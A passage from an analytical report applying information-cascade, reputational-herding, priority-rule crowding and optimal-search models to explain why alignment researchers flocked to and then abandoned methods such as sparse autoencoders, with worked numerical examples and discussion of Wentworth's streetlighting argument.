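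If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten researchers is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400. The odds are the same for each new pair, so the share of cascades that go the wrong way is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent.

A late researcher is therefore right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she had relied on her own trial, so copying is reasonable for her. But if just nine researchers had shared their results and gone with the majority, they would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Because each researcher does what is best for herself, the group doesn't use most of what its members know.

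### A thousand adopters and two trials

In the model, a newcomer who sees that a thousand researchers have adopted a method should be no more confident in it than if she had seen only the first two adopt it, because the other 998 would have adopted it whatever their trials had found. She would do better to ask how many of them tested the method before choosing it and would have dropped it if the test had gone badly.

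That number may drop to one if trials take even a little time or effort. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey shows that only the first person then runs a trial. The second person's trial could at most cancel out the evidence from the first person's choice, so it isn't worth running, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after that. Testing whether an SAE helps with a practical task can take weeks, so this version of the model may be closer to research than the one where trials take no effort.

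An experiment with music gives the clearest evidence that early choices can have lasting effects. In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could download 48 songs by little-known bands. *Of Songs and Men*, by Borghesi and Bouchaud, describes the experiment and uses its results to test a model of imitation. Some visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The experimenters divided the rest among eight copies of the site, each showing how often its own visitors had downloaded each song. The average song got about 2 per cent of the downloads. A song's share typically differed by 0.45 percentage points between groups who chose independently, and by 1.3 points between copies that ranked the songs by popularity. Popular songs also took a larger share of all downloads in those copies. The experiment shows that the same options can end up with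 different winners when people can see what others have picked, though choosing a song is different from judging whether a research method works.

Medicine may offer a closer parallel. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that the routine removal of children's tonsils had spread as a cascade. Surgeons performed the operation on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In England in 1938 the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and local medical opinion was the only explanation anyone could find. Separate cascades would produce such differences, although local training and fees might too. Alignment research has no such separate regions to compare, since researchers in London and San Francisco read the same posts on the same day.

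### Did DeepMind's announcement end a cascade?

Cascades are also fragile in the model, however many people have joined them. Even after thousands of people have adopted a method, one unfavourable published result that is only as reliable as a private trial lowers the probability that the method is good from 75 to 57 per cent. The next researcher whose own trial is unfavourable will then reject the method, so people's own evidence counts again. A published result that is right 88 per cent of the time would reverse the cascade at once, because even researchers with favourable trials would then reject the method.

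Other causes of uniform behaviour should make that behaviour harder to reverse as more people join. Opinion of SAEs turned quickly after Google DeepMind's team reported in March 2025 that they had done worse than simple probes and gave them a lower priority. One bad result should not have mattered much if researchers had stayed with SAEs because of shared software or institutions built around them. The speed fits a cascade better than the snowball that Fujimura described in cancer research. RLHF, by contrast, survived years of published criticism, which suggests that developers had good evidence of their own that it was useful to them. The fall of CCS doesn't show whether researchers had been copying, since a proof should persuade them either way.

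But many researchers may already have had the doubts expressed in the announcement. Bushnaq had publicly criticised SAEs in 2024, and Nanda had largely agreed with him. Smith and colleagues attributed their decision to "this and parallel work", which included the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. That study's companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, called the new results "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months before.

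Private doubts are consistent with a cascade. When a cascade has gone wrong and p is 0.7, about 70 per cent of the people in it have unfavourable evidence of their own but go along because so many others chose the method that they think it is probably good. Published doubts are harder to reconcile with the model, because everyone could read them. If SAE researchers had been in a simple cascade, Bushnaq's posts or the random-weights study of January 2025 should have been enough to end it.

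One possible explanation is that readers trusted DeepMind more. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues call people with more accurate private information "fashion leaders", and show that others may copy such a person immediately even if her information is only slightly better. DeepMind's team had done a lot of SAE research and then chose to stop, so its announcement contained both a result and a choice that others could copy. Some researchers may therefore have stopped working on SAEs because they were imitating others, just as some may have started for that reason. The people agarriga met who dismissed SAEs entirely are a hint of this, since they went further than DeepMind had.

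Experienced SAE researchers probably learned little from the announcement, and it probably affected newcomers more, but nobody surveyed either group beforehand. Records of which projects people started or dropped in January and February 2025 would help test this. If many researchers had already stopped working on SAEs by then, the announcement mostly reflected existing doubts.

Copying also does not guarantee quick reversals. The model assumes that everyone realises the later adopters were copying, but in practice people often treat each adopter as separate evidence. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes models in which people who make this mistake become more and more certain as the herd grows, even when it is wrong. Such a herd could ignore a good deal of bad news. The speed of the SAE correction is therefore stronger evidence against this careless kind of copying than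 for the careful kind.

### When researchers can see results

Researchers usually see each other's results as well as their choices, because they read papers that report how well a method worked. This should weaken a cascade, since bad results keep arriving after people have adopted the method. Farmers in a New Mexico village, another of the 1992 examples, adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old kind. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

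Visible results don't always prevent a wrong cascade, though, because people see results only for options somebody has tried. The survey gives an example in which option A yields either 1 or −1 and option B yields either 2 or −2. If early signs favour A and it yields 1, everyone may stay with it and never discover that B would have yielded 2. Something similar happened with SAEs, which looked better in published results until somebody tried a strong alternative.

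Unpublished failures are a more serious problem. Suppose that 20 teams test a bad method, each test has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the results match that rate exactly, so six teams get a favourable result and 14 an unfavourable one. Someone who saw all 20 results would conclude that the method was almost certainly bad. But if only the six favourable results are published, and a reader takes them for the full record, the odds that the method is good will seem to be (0.7 / 0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1.

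A reader who knew that 20 teams had tried the method could correct for this, because she would notice that 14 of them had published nothing. The survey describes the same contrast in models where people can see who adopted an option but not who rejected it. If they have no idea how many others have already faced the choice, only a cascade of adoption is possible, and in a large population one is certain to occur whether the option is good or bad. If they have some idea of how many have, they can take a small number of adopters as a warning, so a cascade of rejection is possible too.

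Alignment researchers can publish failures unusually easily. Smith and colleagues thought their findings didn't suit a paper, so they released them as informal notes online. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a critical article in Transformer, describes how AI safety researchers built their own system for training, funding and publishing outside universities, which lets them keep up with new models. It warns that this may solve some of academia's problems while creating others. The informal system probably helps against cascades, because a failed experiment that takes an afternoon to write up is more likely to become public than one that needs a full paper and months of review. But researchers still have to want to write it up, and nobody knows how many failed SAE projects were never reported.

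Researchers can also explain their reasons to each other, but this helps less than one might expect. If everyone knew the results of every earlier trial, the group would eventually settle on the right choice. If each person learns only the previous person's result, wrong cascades can still form and last. They can also form if asking for reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point copying is easier than asking.

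Adopting a method in small steps should help more. The model allows only two choices, but a researcher can spend one afternoon a week on a method and adjust that time as she learns more. If colleagues can see how much time she spends on it, they can keep inferring what she has found. Published papers hide most of this, since a paper on SAEs looks the same whether its author is committed to them or was trying them out.

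### Waiting for someone else to go first

In the basic model, everyone has to choose when their turn comes. Real researchers can wait, which is attractive when they can learn from watching someone else's trial. In one model the survey describes, everyone delays until the best-informed person acts, and then all the others copy her at once, so the whole rush depends on one person's information.

The adoption of RLHF looks a little like this, with more than five fairly quiet years before ChatGPT and a rush after it. But competitors could use ChatGPT and see that it worked, so they weren't relying only on OpenAI's choice. Interest in SAEs built up over several months after the first papers, which fits the model less well.

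A related model by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy fits the end of the SAE boom better. In their model, firms keep receiving private information about projects they have already started, and can see when other firms stop. For a long time nothing seems to happen. Then many firms abandon their projects at about the same time, and by the end they have enough evidence to choose correctly. SAE researchers also collected disappointing results for months before a well-known team stopped and opinion turned. If this is the right model, the sudden change of opinion was a delayed response to accumulated evidence, and the people who changed their minds were not especially fickle.

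### Being wrong in company

In the cases so far, people wanted only to make the right choice, but they may also want to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. This can be rational for the manager even though it is wasteful for society.

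Their explanation depends on how others judge ability. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, is that "Smart agents observe a piece of the same truth", while the others observe unrelated noise. A simplified example shows why this rewards agreement. Suppose half of all researchers are able, able ones always reach the same verdict on a method, rightly or wrongly, and the rest guess. Two able researchers always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. If onlookers take both verdicts to be honest, agreement raises the probability that either researcher is able from 50 to 60 per cent, and disagreement lowers it to 33 per cent. A researcher who privately disagrees therefore has a reason to keep quiet. If the method later fails, she and her colleagues can share the blame, since able people would have been misled by the same bad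 luck.

Herding may not depend on the assumption that able people see the same things. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the model produces herding without this assumption, except in special cases.

This kind of herding is plausible in alignment research. A doctoral student has to satisfy a supervisor and later a hiring committee, and few people will blame her for spending 2024 on SAEs, because many respected researchers did the same. If she had spent the year on an unpopular method that failed, she would have had to justify her choice without being able to point to them. Rewards for being first, however, encourage researchers to do work that nobody else has done.

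*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own judgement more and a bad outcome harms them less. It tests this by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. Nanda's well-known team was among the first to say publicly that it was leaving SAEs, which fits this prediction, but there could also be a simpler explanation, that a large team had better evidence.

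An anonymous survey could help distinguish the two kinds of herding. A researcher in an information cascade believes the popular method is probably good, despite her own evidence, while one who is protecting her reputation may work on it even though she believes it is bad. If many SAE researchers in late 2024 had said anonymously that they expected the method to fail, concern for reputation would be the better explanation.

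### What alignment researchers say about deference

Alignment researchers have argued about how far to trust each other's judgement. They have offered testimony and advice, but haven't measured how often people defer or what happens when they do.

The main reason to defer is that nobody has time to investigate everything. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an online essay, suggests choosing one important question each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest. *The problem of graceful deference*, the essay it follows, says people can get by fairly well this way because others have thought hard about many of these questions and can often say correctly what matters.

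Both essays also warn against deference. *Tools for deferring gracefully* says that it causes information cascades and failures that affect many people at once, makes open questions look settled, and weakens people's own motivation. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* complains that few researchers build on what others have learned. It tells readers to study what earlier researchers learned but to "defer as little as possible", especially on the background assumptions that determine what they work on. It says that people often go for years without questioning such assumptions, and by then are too committed to research based on them.

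Buck Shlegeris, posting as Buck (2020), takes a position between these in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*. He thinks it is sometimes reasonable to believe something based on a rough argument, as long as people are clear with themselves that they are doing this. He recommends keeping track of which steps in an argument one hasn't checked or is taking on faith.

In the cascade model, this habit would be most useful if people also made their maps public. A researcher can sensibly work on SAEs because experts recommend them and still tell her colleagues that her own small test went badly. Her choice is no worse for sharing that result, and the next person has more evidence to go on. If she were simply told to defer less, she would have to make a slightly worse choice for the benefit of later researchers, which is a lot to ask of a student with one project to choose.

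Groups can also collect opinions before people influence each other. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones. A funder could ask several teams to test a new alignment method separately and submit their results before seeing anyone else's. If five teams' tests were each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time, more often than a cascade of any length.

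## Do scientific rewards draw too many researchers to the same problem?

Researchers can crowd onto one problem without copying each other or believing anything false. Each may join because the likely reward is still greater than what she could get elsewhere, even though she would prefer fewer rivals. In a cascade, by contrast, earlier choices make a method look better to later researchers.

Most sciences reward researchers by the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Suppose solving a problem is worth 100, both in credit to the solver and in benefit to everyone else. Each researcher who works on it has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, whatever the others do. They are equally able, so each can expect an equal share of the credit. Any other work would be worth 4.

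If n researchers work on the problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so each can expect 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / n. With 22 researchers this comes to 4.10, slightly better than 4. With 23 it falls to 3.96, so people keep joining until there are 22.

A newcomer adds value only if she succeeds and everyone else fails, so the nth researcher adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ on average. The ninth adds 4.30, but the tenth adds 3.87, which is less than the 4 she would have produced elsewhere. Total value is therefore highest with nine researchers.

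| Researchers | Chance that someone solves it | Credit each can expect | Value the last one adds | Total gain over doing other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 61% | 6.81 | 4.30 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.51 | 3.87 | 25.1 |
| 22 | 90% | 4.10 | 1.09 | 2.2 |
| 23 | 91% | 3.96 | 0.98 | −0.9 |

With 22 researchers on the problem, nearly all the benefit of working on it has gone. The last to join expects 4.10 but adds only 1.09, and the difference reduces what the other 21 can expect. Boats fishing a shared lake reduce each other's catch in the same way. Better information can end a cascade, but showing the table to all 22 researchers would not give any of them a reason to leave.

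The same arithmetic can also produce too few researchers. If the solution were worth 1,000 to society but only 100 in credit, the best number of researchers would be 31, but still only 22 would join. Judging whether credit draws too many people to a problem therefore requires an estimate of the solution's value to society. For a method that might prevent an AI disaster, these estimates differ enormously.

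### Can competition spread researchers out?

Philosophers of science have argued that competition for credit can be useful. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) considers a community that can approach one problem in several ways. If every scientist picks the approach most likely to work, they all pick the same one, and nobody is working on an alternative if that approach fails. Scientists who want credit have a reason to try a less promising approach, because they will share the credit with fewer people if it works.

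Suppose ten researchers can choose between approaches A and B. Only one is sound, and everyone correctly thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is A. Anyone working on the sound approach has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that the problem is solved is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ᵃ) through A and 0.4 × (1 − 0.7ᵇ) through B, where a and b are the numbers of researchers on each approach.

| Researchers on A and B | Chance of a solution | Chance of the credit for each person on A | Chance of the credit for each person on B |
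|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58% | 5.8% | – |
| 7 and 3 | 81% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 83% | 8.8% | 7.6% |

If all ten researchers start on A, some will move to B for a better chance of the credit. They stop moving when seven are on A and three are on B, because anyone who switched after that would have a worse chance. This split is almost as good as the best possible one, and much better than having everyone work on A.

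This is consistent with the first calculation, because Kitcher's scientists choose only between approaches to a single problem and have no other problems to work on. A field could therefore have too many people on one problem and still divide them sensibly between approaches.

The argument holds only if researchers know roughly how promising each approach is and how many people are working on it, can switch easily, and get the credit if they succeed as outsiders. These conditions often fail. A doctoral student who has spent two years learning to train SAEs will find it hard to move to an approach that nobody around her understands, and her supervisor may not be able to judge the result.

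Michael Strevens defended the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He compared it with other ways of rewarding scientists, including one that rewards everyone whose research programme reaches its goal, even if another programme got there first. That scheme gives scientists a reason to join a small, slow programme that will probably finish second. Under the priority rule there is no reward for finishing second, so more of them join the stronger programme. Strevens thought this was right because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

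That assumption is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, which only has to be found once, but much less so where a first result is unreliable. Alignment researchers learned a lot about SAEs when several teams tested them on similar tasks and got similarly poor results. A strict priority rule would have rewarded only the earliest of those teams. Both arguments also start with a fixed set of approaches, so they don't explain who will invent a new one.

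The scientists in Kitcher's model know which approach is more promising, but spread out because they take account of the competition. *Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape* (Ying, Venkatramanan and Chiu, 2015) simulates researchers who don't. They move around a grid of 2,500 topics of varying value, and each topic loses value as people work on it. "Experts" go to the most valuable topic they can see, "followers" prefer topics where others are working, and "mavericks" prefer topics nobody has visited.

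Among populations of fewer than about 150 researchers, those made up entirely of experts extracted the most value from the grid. In larger populations the experts crowded one another, because they all recognised the same topics as the best. For the same reason, experts in mixed populations did worse when they could see further. Mavericks covered the most topics, but many had to leave the profession early when past achievements lost their value quickly. The grid is invented, so the figure of 150 doesn't apply outside the simulation, but the result shows that good judgement can itself cause crowding if everyone has it and nobody allows for what the others will choose.

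### Who joins a race, and what sharing does to it

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) extends the crowding calculation to scientists of unequal ability. Each has some "scientific capital", h, which covers skill, staff and equipment. The problem has difficulty d, and a scientist's chance of solving it in any short period is proportional to h/d. The first to solve it receives a reward V. Everyone who enters loses a fixed amount F, for example by having to learn new techniques, and gives up ordinary research worth x per unit of capital per unit of time.

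If the entrants have total capital H, a scientist wins with probability h/H and the race lasts d/H on average. Her expected payoff is therefore (V − xd) × h/H − F.

In one example from Bergstrom and colleagues, three scholars are deciding whether to try to decipher some ancient symbols. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob 5 and Carol 4, with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice's expected gain is 6 and Bob's is 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. If Alice and Carol entered instead, Bob would have no reason to join, but Bergstrom and colleagues consider this less likely because Carol has less to gain than Bob from competing and more to lose from entering by mistake. In general, their model predicts that the scientists with the most capital will compete to solve a big new problem and the rest will stay away.

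SAEs don't fit that prediction, since students and independent researchers joined in large numbers. The model can explain this if the fixed cost was low. If F falls from 4 to 1 in the example, Carol can expect 2.16 and all three enter. Free software and ready-trained SAEs lowered this fixed cost, so the tools that Fujimura emphasised may also make crowding worse.

Bergstrom and colleagues find that a race can attract too many scientists or too few. They also question the common belief that publishing partial results always speeds up science. Suppose two microbiologists, Daniela with 10 units of capital and Elton with 6, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks. They must first sequence its genome, which earns a reward of 60, and then work out how the mutations act, which earns 30 and has a higher fixed cost. If they can publish each stage separately, Elton competes for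 the first and then drops out, because he would expect to lose 0.375 on the second. Both stay to the end if they can publish only the complete solution.

With these figures, solving the whole problem takes an average of 2.44 units of time with sharing and 2.31 without it. Bergstrom and colleagues also conclude that society is better off overall without sharing in this case. That conclusion is less secure, because the time saved is only about 5 per cent and has to be weighed against the burden on society of Elton's extra work. The example is most useful for showing how researchers can crowd onto the easy, well-rewarded part of a problem and neglect the rest. SAE researchers may have done the same when they invented variants and left the practical tests to others.

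*Research cycles* (2010), by Yann Bramoullé and Gilles Saint-Paul, models how such choices change over time. Scientists in the model want recognition from other scientists, and they divide their effort between improving existing fields and inventing new ones. Under some conditions, the system settles into a steady state in which they invent new fields all the time. Under others, they alternate between periods of invention and periods when everyone works on existing fields. Effort can move elsewhere without anyone being disappointed with a field. The burst of SAE variants in 2024 looks like a period of improvement, but a single episode can't show that there is a cycle.

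### How strongly researchers follow large topics

Several teams have used publication records to measure whether scientists prefer popular topics. In *Do scientists trace hot topics?* (2013), Wei, Li and colleagues used 315,082 research papers that the American Physical Society published between 1976 and 2009. Each paper carries one or more of 5,472 subject codes. For each year from 1995, they counted each subject's earlier papers and recorded the subjects of the new papers. They then fitted a formula in which a subject with k earlier papers attracts new ones in proportion to k^α.

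If α is 0, large and small subjects attract equal numbers of new papers. If α is 1, a subject ten times as large attracts ten times as many, as would happen if every existing paper led to the same number of new ones. Wei and colleagues found values between 0.52 and 0.87, so a subject ten times as large attracted about three to seven times as many new papers.

They interpret this as evidence that scientists generally follow hot topics, although less strongly than people follow what is popular in most of the other areas they compared. The numbers can also be read less dramatically, because with α below 1, a large subject attracts more papers in total than a small one but fewer per existing paper, so it grows more slowly in percentage terms. In a runaway bandwagon, we would expect large subjects to have faster percentage growth than small ones.

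Li, Yang and colleagues (2016) repeated the analysis for four disciplines in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly*. Mathematicians favoured large topics the most, although the team had expected them to be among the most independent. In all four disciplines, this tendency was weaker in leading journals than elsewhere.

| Discipline | α in leading journals | α in other journals | New papers in a subject ten times as large (leading; other) |
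|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 3.9 times; 5.4 times |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 | 4.8 times; 8.3 times |
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 | 3.3 times; 4.4 times |
| Biomedical science | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.1 times; 2.8 times |

Neither study can show why researchers prefer large topics. As Li and colleagues point out, the largest topics may also be the most valuable, and nobody has a good objective measure of a topic's scientific value. If a hundred physicists separately read a strong result and start working on it, α rises as it would if they had copied each other or sought the same grant.

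The word "hot" can also mislead here, because both studies measure a topic by how many papers it has accumulated over many years, and an old subject can be large even if hardly anyone still finds it exciting. Li and colleagues therefore prefer the word "large". SAEs were a small but very hot topic in early 2024, so these results do little to explain why people took them up so quickly.

Chinese authors followed large topics more closely than American, German or Japanese authors did. Li and colleagues suggest two explanations, but tested neither. They suspect that the difference is partly due to the bonuses Chinese researchers received for the number of papers they published. They also suggest that a country whose research is developing quickly may concentrate on established subjects while it catches up.

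Another question is what a researcher loses by changing topics. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the same society's journals. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared at least one cited source, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They then measured how often each physicist's consecutive papers were on different topics.

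Zeng and colleagues found that physicists who began their careers more recently had about as many topics as earlier ones, but alternated between them more often. The most productive tenth switched less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average throughout. This suggests that frequent early switching may harm a researcher's career, although successful researchers may simply have less reason to switch. The study could not include people who switched topics, failed and left physics before they had written enough papers to qualify. It also did not measure whether people were moving towards popular topics or away from them.

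Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans provide the best evidence on risk in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015). They analysed millions of biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals scientists had studied together. A paper could introduce a new chemical, connect two that nobody had connected before, or look further into a known relationship. The riskier strategies were rare. Papers that used them were more likely to become highly cited, but not by enough to offset the greater risk of having nothing to publish. The abstracts alone can't support that comparison, because failed projects don't produce any. Prizewinners took such risks more often, which fits the idea that some scientists gamble on a slim chance of extraordinary success.

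If unusual projects earn less credit on average than ordinary ones, credit doesn't encourage enough people to pursue them, which is a difficulty for Kitcher's argument. But unusual projects may earn less credit because they are less likely to be good, and citations don't measure how much society would have gained from more of them.

### What alignment researchers are paid for

The priority rule accounts for only some of the rewards alignment researchers receive. Citations matter to them, but so do jobs at AI companies, fellowships, grants from a few funders, and standing on the online forums where much of the field's discussion happens. Several of these rewards don't go only to whoever is first. A student who builds the tenth variant of an SAE gets little credit for the discovery, but she has shown a future employer that she can train models, write good code and finish a project.

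Researchers also gain skills and reputation from working on a problem, which makes crowding worse. In the first example, suppose these are worth 2 to everyone who works on the problem, whether or not anyone solves it, and other work is still worth 4. People will then join as long as their share of the credit is at least 2, so there will be 49 researchers rather than 22. If the extra 2 only helps them compete with each other for jobs, the best number is still nine. If it reflects skills that they later use on something more important, some of the apparent waste is training. Some of the apparent waste in SAE research probably was training, since the skills carry over to probes.

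Forum standing can also reward researchers for criticizing a popular method. Refuting a method that hundreds of people use is more interesting than refuting one that nobody has heard of, so the reward for criticism grows with the method's popularity. In a field where people can publish negative results informally within days, this may limit how long researchers crowd around a method. It would also help explain why several teams tested SAEs against simple alternatives at about the same time, though they had good scientific reasons too.

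The crowding model is consistent with what happened to SAEs, but so are the other models. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, which is a claim about the value of additional work, as the crowding model is. To test it, someone would have to show that researchers who started SAE projects later added less than they could have elsewhere, and that they could have known this when they started. It would also help to ask those researchers how they felt about the competition. Someone who is copying others finds a new entrant reassuring, and someone who benefits from shared software may find her useful, but in the crowding model she is only a rival.

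### Wentworth's argument

The best-known argument that alignment researchers choose the wrong problems is about which projects survive. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of those that determine whether humanity survives. He says he takes this as given and is trying to explain how it came about.

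His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends several months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He produces small but concrete results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field loses Alice and keeps Bob, even though neither has changed the other's mind and the funders may be sincere.

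Selective funding can quickly shift a field toward tractable problems. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and that 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second have results after six months. If only those people get more funding, 5 remain on hard problems and 30 on tractable ones. The even split has become six to one without herding or competition for credit. Wentworth himself notes that this process would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. It can therefore explain why tractable work is common without showing that researchers are wrong to choose it.

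Wentworth adds two explanations. AI companies may adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with building advanced AI quickly. Individual researchers may also "flinch" from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it, because they don't know how to start, and then persuade themselves that an easier one is still useful. He thinks the field recruits too many ordinary science and engineering students and needs people with roughly the ability of someone with a physics doctorate. He would like these more able researchers to form a separate community so that the existing one doesn't draw them back to easier work.

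Many researchers disagreed. One reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". If one problem is ten times as important as another but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, the reviewer reasoned, the less important problem is the better choice. The same reviewer said that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of people on MATS, a training programme, and that most of the essay is a complaint that other people's taste in research differs from his. Another reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

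Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied that most work in every field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that fields progress anyway because a few people do good work. He compared alignment with language models, which many experts had dismissed as shallow pattern-matching before they turned out to be a large step forward. Wentworth answered that he objected less to the amount of poor work than to the fact that it attracted the most followers. Gao pointed out that this had been true of language models too, since some of the most important papers had received little attention when they came out.

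Other critics question Wentworth's psychological explanation. If researchers hold on to bad projects only because they flinch from the reasons against them, it's hard to see how anyone could show that they weren't flinching, since Wentworth can treat any defence of a project as a rationalisation. His selection argument is therefore the easiest part of his case to test. A funder could compare its renewal decisions for hard and tractable projects, and ask independent experts to rate the importance of each problem without knowing which projects had produced results.

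The three methods in this report give his argument mixed support. CCS was an attempt at something close to Alice's problem, and most people gave it up after the proof against it. Inventing SAE variants resembles Bob's work. But selection for concrete results should have kept people working on SAEs in 2025, when new variants were still as easy to invent. Instead, prominent researchers left because they decided the results were not useful enough.

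Wentworth did not see SAEs as a typical case either. He told Gao that interpretability had a healthier culture than most alignment research and that, with about ten times as much time, it might plausibly be on course to handle the core problems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a conference that Wentworth held up as a model, called SAEs exciting and found blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. Google DeepMind's later decision to start from tasks with measurable progress is close to what Wentworth was warning against.

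## Could the same rise and fall occur without any herding?

A method can become popular and then disappoint even if researchers don't copy each other. They may sensibly try a method that is unlikely to work and drop it when it fails, the first results may have been lucky, or the field may have grown faster than the work on the method.

### Trying the long shot first

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and an 80 per cent chance of saving nothing. The interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

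The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and developing only alpha is worth 55.5 on average, compared with 19.7 for only omega. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, and starting with alpha 55.9. If omega succeeds, the department never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. If the department starts with alpha and saves 100, omega is no longer worth trying, so the department will never find out whether omega could have saved 240.

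The difference is less than 1 per cent, and alpha is the better choice if the department can fund only one project. But a field that put its early effort into omega, as advised, would give it up four times out of five. This would look like a fashion from outside, even though every decision had been correct.

Weitzman's general rule gives each option a "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would leave a researcher indifferent between taking it immediately and paying to try the option first. She should try the option with the highest price first, and stop once she has found something worth more than the price of every untried option. If delays don't matter, an option that costs c to try and yields R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a price of R − c/p. Suppose an ambitious method has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100 and costs 5 to test, while a modest one has a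 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and costs 4. Each has an expected gain of 5, but their reservation prices are 50 and about 5.6, so she should try the ambitious method first.

Weitzman's searcher can't abandon an option halfway, but the researcher in Roberts and Weitzman's *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981) can. In their model, a project pays nothing until it is finished, but each stage improves the estimate of what it will be worth. They assume that the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Starting can then be worthwhile even if the estimated benefit is negative, provided that its standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. For example, if finishing would cost 10 and the standard deviation is 20, the project is worth starting whenever the estimate is above about −10. The early stages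 may show that the estimate was too low, and if they don't, the researcher can stop.

These models explain why someone would try an unlikely method, but not why hundreds of people would work on it at once. Weitzman left parallel research out of his model. Johnson (2007) gives a possible reason in *Optimal learning and new technology bubbles*, which is about investment in new industries. Nobody knows how well a new technology will pay at large scale, and random shocks obscure the results of small investments. Investing heavily gives clearer information, so the best plan can be to build too much, learn the right size, and then shrink. Johnson's model has only one investor, who has nobody to copy. He does not offer it as a general theory of booms, and notes that in some other models the need to learn makes people cautious instead.

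Explanations that don't involve herding also need to be tested. In a 2009 paper on technology bubbles, Pástor and Veronesi proposed that share prices can fall during a successful technological revolution because widespread adoption makes the technology's risks harder to avoid. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) found that with the theory's standard settings, a price bubble appears only if firms must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt. If they can choose the best time to adopt, prices rise steadily. The theory also implies that prices start to fall while expected profits are still rising, but both fell together in the dotcom crash.

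CCS fits sensible exploration well. It took few resources to test, it would have been very valuable if it had worked where people couldn't check a model's answers, and researchers moved on soon after the proof against it. Exploration also explains why researchers took up SAEs and later left them, but it explains less well what they did in between. It was reasonable to start on SAEs and to put substantial resources into finding out whether they worked in large models. But someone exploring efficiently would also have tested early whether SAEs helped with a practical task. Researchers instead spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed model activations.

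### Lucky first results

Suppose ten new methods each truly improve a score by 5 points, but the measurement error in each test has a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the method with the best result will show an improvement of about 12.7 points. If researchers test it again, they should expect an improvement of only 5 points, about 60 per cent less, even though the method hasn't changed and everyone who adopted it was following published evidence.

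| Methods tested | Average best result, error of 5 | Average best result, error of 2.5 | Expected result on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 5 |
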